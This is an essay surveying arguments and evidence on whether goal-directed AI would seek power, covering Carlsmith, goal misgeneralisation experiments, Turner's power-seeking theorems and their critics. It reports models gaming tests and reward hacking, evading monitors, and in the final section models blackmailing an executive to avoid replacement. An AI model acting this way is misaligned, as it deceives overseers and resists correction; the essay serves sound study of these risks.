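Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses a more demanding idea, "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Someone travelling from New York to San Francisco does this when she compares flights, works out when to leave home and changes her plans if the airline cancels her flight. Carlsmith adds "strategic awareness", which a planner has if its models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what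 would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its planning.

These conditions are weaker than they may sound. The objectives can be complex or temporary, and they do not have to be written down anywhere inside the system. The system only has to do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, and it does not have to plan all the time. Carlsmith's test is therefore similar to Dennett's but harder to pass, because a system can behave as if it has a goal without behaving as if it plans.

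The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". A patient waiting for test results understands the word "benign" partly through what is at stake for her, whereas a program has nothing at stake. Some philosophers conclude that only something with a body and a place in a society can have goals. Bales thinks this argument has some weight but doubts that it is decisive. Developers might one day build machines that care about things, and machines may be dangerous even if they don't.

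To threaten human dominance, an AI system would need planning and strategic awareness, because without them it could not foresee that people were about to stop it and act before they did. It would not need to care about anything. If an agent that manages a company's accounts hides money from the auditors because its plan depends on the money, the company has the same problem whether or not the agent cares. The system would not need to be conscious either, for the same reason, although consciousness would matter a great deal to how people should treat it. Nor would it need malice, just as people came to dominate gorillas without hating them.

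### From thermostats to agents

The table applies these definitions to five systems. It leaves out caring, because none of the five clearly gives a damn in Haugeland's sense.

| System | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Does it plan? | Is it strategically aware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly | No | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes | Very little, if at all | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | No |
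| Chatbot playing a role | Yes, while the role lasts | Unclear | It has the knowledge but may not plan with it |
| Agent working alone for a day | Yes | Yes | It has the knowledge and may plan with it |

A thermostat follows a rule that turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees, and saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees adds nothing to that description. If someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on and does nothing about the window. A guided missile is more flexible, since it turns when its target turns, but it cannot wait for a better moment to strike.

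Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, as an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. AlphaZero can sacrifice a queen to win, but it cannot try to stop someone from unplugging it, because its model contains only the game. So a machine can pursue a goal much better than any person and still be no threat to human dominance.

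The chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a novelist asks it to speak as an AI plotting to escape its makers. Its replies might describe a sensible plan, and the character's goal would help the novelist predict the next reply. Carlsmith would not count this as agentic planning if the chatbot only produces a plan on request and doesn't use it to achieve anything. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in Nature in 2023 that people should think of chatbots as playing characters. They also warned that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real harm if it could use tools such as email.

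A software company might leave an agent alone for a day to repair a slow database. The agent makes a plan, tests it and revises it. The model behind it has learned enough about companies, passwords and off switches to answer both of Carlsmith's questions about power. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the agent uses this knowledge when it plans. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That claim is much harder to defend now that, in METR's tests, agents complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

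The agent in this example got its goal from the company, and it may have no goal once the database is fixed. It would have a goal of its own, in the sense that matters here, if training had left it pursuing something nobody asked for.

### Measuring how goal-directed a model is

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By this standard, a weak chess player who concentrates is more goal-directed than a grandmaster who plays carelessly. Their score can be written as

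GD = (A − R) / (F − R)

Here A is the model's average result, R is the average result of acting at random, and F is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The models played a text game with blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To estimate F, the researchers separately asked each model to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder that made errors of the same size. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated builder reaches 18 and the model reaches 17. The model's score is then 2/3.

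Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task than when that was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but carried on without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable property of each model.

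These tests date from early 2025, and their main tasks involved at most five blocks, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal rather than none. Worries about human dominance mostly concern goals outside the instructions, which this method cannot detect.

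A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, and tested how it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was steering towards the goal rather than repeating a familiar route.

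The researchers then trained a small separate network called a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on the reconstructed grid. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to have come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Other probes predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but its next five moves only 7% of the time. This is evidence of planning, though only over short distances. The researchers have not yet shown that the internal map causes the moves, because altering single layers of the network did not reliably change what the model did.

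Models from different companies also differ widely in how often they mention their goals. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Google's Gemini referred explicitly to the goal of the game in 58.5% of its plans, Anthropic's Claude in 3.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Overall, models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they referred to the goal and 4.1 on other turns. This is weak evidence about goals, since a good player can aim to win without writing that down every turn.

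### Steady goals or a hot mess

A machine would find it hard to take power if it kept changing direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same questions many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy. Variance is the part that varies, as when the scale is off by a different amount each time. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

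Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every task and leading model measured. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that machines will naturally become single-minded as they become more capable.

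But incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, and tasks that are hard for today's models may be easy for later ones. The tests also had known right answers, so they would have missed any unwanted goal that did not affect the model's answers. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on badly chosen rewards relatively more important.

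### How unwanted goals arise

Developers usually shape a modern AI system's goals by rewarding some of its behaviour during training, rather than by programming the goals directly. The system may learn to pursue something they did not intend.

One cause is a badly chosen reward, which encourages something other than what the developers want. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program whose developers wanted it to win a boat race but rewarded it for points in the game. It learned to steer in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming".

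A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, which researchers call "goal misgeneralisation". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. It received a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

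The agent still opened chests, so it had not entirely swapped one goal for another, but it had come to value keys for their own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, helps explain why training did not correct this. When there are 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys in this way does almost as well as one that values only chests. The difference becomes clear when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. A developer who tested the agent only in mazes like those used in training would have thought it had learned the right goal.

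Langosco and colleagues also made Dennett's idea precise enough to calculate. They compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely the path would be if the agent were only following fixed reactions. In a small grid, they considered a path that led reliably to where the goal used to be, and calculated a probability above 99.9% that it came from something goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a path that got stuck when the starting point changed. The agent failed in both cases, but only the first failure involved competently pursuing something else.

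Even so, the word "goal" can suggest more unity than these systems have. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent on a game in which a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. One part of the agent chose its actions, and another estimated how good each situation was. The second part rated positions next to the wall highest, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The two parts had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin.

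More varied training helped a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for an agent that collected apples and used shields against monsters. After training only on short games, it kept collecting shields when no monsters were left. An agent trained on longer games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost perfectly. The remedy works well when developers know which situations to add, but they cannot add every situation an agent will meet in the world.

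### Do language models know better?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals can go wrong in both ways but doubts that they will go wrong badly enough to matter. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten human dominance, an AI would have to give very little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

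Thorstad argues that the usual examples do not come close to this, and that many of them depend on very simple systems. A program that has only run through mazes has no information about what chests are for, whereas a language model has been trained on text about nearly everything people know and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Thorstad tested Stuart Russell's example in which people tell a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives without causing needless harm.

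He is right that language models understand such instructions much better than the boat-racing program understood racing. Nobody has to tell them that a cure for cancer should not involve giving people cancer. But a model's account of what it would do is poor evidence of what it will do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by interfering with the scoring instead of solving the problem. METR asked o3 ten times whether a plan to do this fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

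The cheating was uncommon in METR's larger set of tasks, occurring in 0.7% of runs, but much more common where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. METR thinks models may treat some tests as games in which unusual solutions are fair. That could excuse some of o3's cheating, but understanding what people want still doesn't guarantee that a model will do it.

Later research found similar behaviour outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users would not want. In one, a customer-service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its target only by recording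 sales that did not count. All the leading models tested gamed the rules at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed the rules 32% to 170% more often, depending on the pair. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. In these models, training that improved reasoning made one kind of misbehaviour more common, whereas Thorstad expects errors in a system's goals to become rarer as it grows more capable and trains in more varied situations. The researchers designed the settings to make gaming easy, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

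Like the maze agent, language models can learn or follow the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the training set was A, and the model learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. Arghal and colleagues tested their language model with a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

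That result supports both sides. The model could identify what the key was for, and its behaviour still changed when a useless key was nearby. But it reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so the distraction had very little effect on its success. The maze agent had a much stronger tendency to pursue keys.

More seriously, a model that learns to cheat may become worse in other ways. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the same effect at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found some broader misalignment, but the rates were too low and uncertain for them to conclude much about one proposed remedy.

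The evidence therefore refutes the part of Thorstad's reply that relies on understanding, because models sometimes do what they can correctly describe as unwanted. It does not refute his claim about scale, because cheating on a programming task is far less extreme than valuing something so highly that disempowering humanity seems justified, and none of these studies found a model with a goal like that. Still, this is only modest reassurance. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to say so, and METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

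### Would a cleverer machine have better goals?

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, people can't rely on an intelligent machine to notice that its goal is foolish and give it up. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to calculating more digits of pi. It might know that people find this pointless without sharing their values. Bostrom says "almost" because there are exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

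Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill in finding effective means to an end. On this definition the thesis is hard to deny, since a driver's skill at finding routes does not determine the destination. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accepted the thesis under this definition in 2021, but argued that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a machine would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. In their view, people who warn about AI use the narrow meaning of intelligence to argue that a machine could have any goal, and the richer meaning to argue that it would be powerful enough to threaten everyone.

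This is a good objection to careless versions of the argument, but both of its main steps are doubtful. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such moral self-examination. Those people could reflect on their goals, but either did not or were satisfied with what they found. Reflection may also make goals more consistent without making them kinder. And a machine might not need the richer kind of intelligence to be dangerous, since skill in finding means to a goal could be enough to design weapons or deceive officials.

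But the orthogonality thesis is weaker than people often think, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out in 2015 that the goals of real systems will depend on what their makers want and how they train them. Nobody is going to pick a machine's goals at random, and developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful. The thesis does mean that we can't count on intelligence alone to make machines good, but any reason to expect bad goals has to come from evidence about training, such as the studies of cheating.

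### Building AI without goals

If goals are the danger, developers could try to leave them out. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One service might design a bridge, another might test the design, and a third might estimate its cost. Each would do a limited job and then stop, and people would decide what to build. The whole collection could be superintelligent without containing a single agent with plans for the world.

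Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a different design with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" is meant to explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the evidence, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research and to supervise AI agents. If an agent proposed to delete a hospital's backup files, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate control would block the deletion if the chance was too high.

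Some important work clearly does not need an agent. Carlsmith gives the examples of translation and protein classification, and notes that the danger of agents gives people a reason to prefer other kinds of AI. Everitt and colleagues hope that measuring goal-directedness will help developers choose how much of it to build in, but they acknowledge that developers could use the same measurements to train models to be more goal-directed.

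Both designs would be hard to keep free of goals. A planner can consist of many parts that do not plan, as Carlsmith points out, so someone could connect Drexler's services into a system that chose projects and carried them out. Someone could also turn Bengio's question-answering machine into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and having another program carry out each answer. A person would have to make these conversions, but Carlsmith also worries that planning could appear without anyone building it, because training a system to do complicated tasks well may be the same as training it to plan.

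Commercial pressure also favours agents, as Gwern Branwen predicted. A developer that sold only non-agentic systems would lose customers to its rivals, while everyone would share the benefit of its precaution. A company that used Bengio's design to supervise its agents would have less of this problem, because it could keep selling them. But every action the supervisor blocked by mistake would make the agents less useful, so the company would have a reason to raise the level of risk at which the supervisor blocks an action.

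## Would a machine with goals seek power?

The usual argument that a machine with goals might take control from people is that power helps with almost any goal, including the many that don't seem to involve power. A machine might want to prove theorems, win at chess or, if its training went slightly wrong, collect useless keys, and more power could help it do any of these. If this is right, a machine could threaten human dominance even if it had no interest in ruling anyone.

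### Why a chess robot might want money

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented the argument at a conference in 2008. Another speaker, discussing the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could be harmful, according to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009).

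A chess robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, as Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out. It also can't win games if someone switches it off or reprograms it to play draughts. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) concluded that almost all advanced systems would try to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources.

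Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. His list included survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Most of these are forms of power in Carlsmith's sense.

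Some items on the list have less support than others. Bales and colleagues mention an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control the goals of the improved version, the same problem people face with AI.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Roughly, an agent is irrational if it ignores the means to a goal it has, but once it drops the goal, it can no longer be neglecting that goal. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine deciding whether to let engineers change its goals still has its old goals, and it can foresee that the change would make them harder to achieve.

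### The urge to dominate

Many people first object that machines have no ambition. Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He pointed out that a machine could be fully capable of solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, made a similar case in Scientific American in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because humans have both. Evolution gave social animals that drive because high status helped them survive and reproduce, but AI systems don't develop under that pressure. LeCun has also cited orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating each other.

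This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine would want power for its own sake, but it doesn't address Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and this reason comes from the task rather than from a survival instinct. In the same way, a person can apply for a promotion only to pay for her daughter's medical treatment, with no wish to manage anybody.

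LeCun also answered this point in a 2019 online debate with Russell, saying that people would have to be extremely foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards. But this is a different objection, because it implies that some goals would lead a machine to seek power and relies on developers to choose and instil better ones.

Arguments for instrumental convergence tend to assume a machine with one overriding goal, to which everything else is a means. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that truly intelligent machines would instead have to be flexible and opportunistic, like evolved agents, which have many competing values. Someone who wants to be rich usually also wants sleep and friends, which limits what she will do for money. But having many goals is only a partial safeguard, since politicians and generals have them too, and some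 have started wars to gain power.

### Useful, wanted, or wanted at any price

Bostrom moved quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. Thorstad argues that people who worry about AI need a still stronger claim, and he separates three that are easy to confuse:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
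3. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. He thinks people don't try to take over the world partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

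The time and effort needed to gain power can deter an agent even if it has no moral objection to seeking it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have no conscience to restrain it, but it would have to stop calculating, or calculate more slowly, while it worked on taking control of power stations.

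Some people reply that a superintelligence would give up very little by gaining power. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what an agent wants, so this argument already assumes something about the machine's desires. This is fair, but it seems less convincing for a machine with plenty of spare capacity. If the pi calculator could run a million copies of itself, it might assign a thousand of them to acquiring more computers and barely slow its calculations.

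### Turner's theorem

Examples like these cannot show how common power-seeking would be among all the goals a machine might have, so several researchers have tried to prove general results. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021).

They describe the world as a set of *states*. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen, and an action is a move in some direction. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and the agent tries to make the following total as large as possible:

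V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the agent's current state, s₁ is the next one, and so on. R is the reward for being in a state, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward one turn away is worth half as much as one now, and a reward two turns away is worth a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is called patient because it gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

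Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward, however patient the agent is.

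Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave a state, that state's power is 1/2, the average of a single random reward. If the agent can move to any one of *n* other states and stay there for good, it will pick the best one, whose reward is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Two options therefore give a power of 2/3, and four options give 4/5. Power increases with the number of options, even though no state contains anything like money or weapons.

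Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that most of the resulting functions favour one action over another if at least as many make it the better choice as make it the worse one. They proved that, under certain conditions, an action is favoured in this sense when the options it leads to include a copy of the options the other action leads to, whichever reward function they start from.

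### One time in five

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. If it goes through one, it shuts down permanently. The other leads to a corridor with four rooms, and the agent can enter any one of them and stay there. The rewards for all the states are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties.

A very patient agent's choice depends almost entirely on where it ends up. It has five possible final states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in five and the agent prefers the corridor the other four times. Shuffling the rewards gives the same result, because five different rewards can be distributed among five states in 120 ways, and shutdown gets the highest in 24 of them.

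An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor, so it would choose shutdown half the time. The tendency to avoid shutdown comes from patience and from the number of things the agent could do later.

With *n* other final states, shutdown is best for a fraction 1/(*n* + 1) of reward functions:

| Other final states | How often shutdown is best |
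|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that having more options can raise this guarantee, to at least three quarters in one small example. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

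The agent in this example avoids shutdown without any fear of death. Being off is one outcome among many, and the agent avoids it because it might prefer any of the others.

The tendency to seek power is not universal. In one environment described in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's explanation of the theorem for general readers, about 91% of reward functions lead the agent to a dead end instead of a path that offers another choice. Whether a step is useful also depends on what the agent can already do. For example, driving to the airport is a sensible start for most long journeys, but not for someone whose private jet is outside the house.

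The proof also covers only ideal agents that can see everything relevant and always make the best choice. Real AI systems meet neither condition, though Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to apply more widely. In 2023 Turner added a note to the explanation saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it portrays rewards very unrealistically. Rewards shape a system during training, but the system may not end up pursuing them, as with the agent that ran past the coin. His later work with Tadepalli does not assume perfect choices and treats rewards more realistically.

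### Sheep, old ladies and other objections

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics. He argues that the theorem shows that many agents would avoid shutdown to keep their options open, but not that they would go as far as disempowering humanity, as the argument about human dominance requires. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others. "Power" in their theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent could want power for a purpose such as saving whales.

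He also thinks the problem might be too easy to fix. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states in the example with the four rooms, it contains 20 of the 24 final states, so by the same counting argument the agent would prefer to go there for about 83% of reward functions. By this reasoning, developers could make machines safe by adding more harmless states.

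The natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because if 20 ways of counting sheep are one outcome, the number of outcomes depends on which differences the agent cares about. A defender could say that most goals concern the outside world, where differences matter more. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about what goals machines will have, and the theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

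His last objection, about the shuffling, seems to me the most serious. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He gives helping a value of 1 and robbing a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding other crimes he could commit, such as blackmail or murder, increases the number of shuffles in which he does something terrible, but hardly makes him more likely to do so. As Goertzel pointed out, trained systems do not get their goals at random either.

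Turner and colleagues had acknowledged part of this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But the objection does not show that trained systems will be safe. Training could encourage power-seeking, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent cannot finish a task once it is switched off. Researchers would have to test whether training does this, because counting shuffled rewards cannot settle the question.

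### What random desires would lead to

Gallow accepts much of what Bostrom assumes, for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. In a single choice between any two actions, her desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. This holds even if only one action would gain her a fortune, because nothing is known about whether she would like the results.

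He finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes several choices in sequence. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. She is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. And she tends to prefer choices that allow her more choices later.

The last of these explains the corridor result. In Gallow's version, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She is as likely to prefer the first prize to the second as the second to the first, but she is much less likely to prefer the first to all the rest, so she will usually wait. If there are ten prizes and her desire for each is drawn in the same way, she would take the first only a tenth of the time.

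A similar comparison explains why she would tend to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and be certain to get a third. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she likes most, she will keep her desires two times in three.

Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia, an AI with random desires, can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. All else being equal, she is more likely to prefer roulette, because it could lead to many more choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources or better technology either. Killing off humanity might even leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, since people tend to force decisions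 on her.

He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. A bias can also make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

### What defenders can answer

Gallow's own results give some support to the view that a machine with goals would seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that his analysis still finds biases towards keeping one's desires and having more choices later, but accepts that the size of these biases is an open question. A machine that resisted changes to its goals would be hard to correct even if it didn't seek money.

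Bales and colleagues add that Gallow's negative results, like Turner's positive ones, assume that goals are sampled at random. If the goals of real systems are not random, we can learn little about them from either result. A company that trains an agent to run a business for years will probably produce an agent whose goals make money useful, whatever the average randomly sampled goal might be.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the most careful defence of the idea that they would. In his account, one position gives more power than another if an agent there could do everything it could do in the other, and more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power helps with every possible aim, as money roughly does, any agent that cares at all about what happens will choose it, and will accept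 at least a small loss or risk to get it.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent faces five possible outcomes and can press one of two buttons. The first rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other four equally likely. The second gives one outcome of its choice a 3/7 chance and each of the others a 1/7 chance. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should press the first button. An agent that wants only one outcome should press the second, which gives that outcome a 3/7 chance instead of 1/4. Neither button simply gives more power, so predicting the agent's choice requires knowing something about its goals.

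Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. Instrumental convergence is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in many ordinary situations.

Bostrom's thesis is a better guide to whether an agent will seek power when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would let it bring about almost any outcome, including the one it likes most. Most agents would find this tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. The thesis is much less useful for predicting behavior in a world with many strong competitors, where even the most powerful cannot control everything. It therefore applies best to the case people fear most, but only if a machine could actually gain nearly absolute power.

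Tarsney also thinks the exact probability matters less than critics suppose, because an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be plenty of reason to worry. He doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is that high. He is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, since it is unclear how hard it will be to train these tendencies out of AI systems.

### Tests on current models

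Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no public examples of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. Experiments had found that larger language models were more likely to express a wish for power or to avoid shutdown, but expressing a wish in answer to a question is not the same as acting on it. Several of the AI safety researchers she interviewed said experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

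Researchers have since tested how models behave in situations where seeking power or avoiding shutdown would help them. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", led by Aengus Lynch, which tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model managed email for an invented company and had the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

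Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals. Telling the models not to do such things made the behaviour much less common but didn't eliminate it.

This behavior is much closer to what Omohundro predicted than a gridworld agent's avoidance of a particular square. The models often described the ethical problem before they sent the threat. To resemble these models, Thorstad's bank robber would have to know that robbery was wrong, plan it anyway and explain that the money was important.

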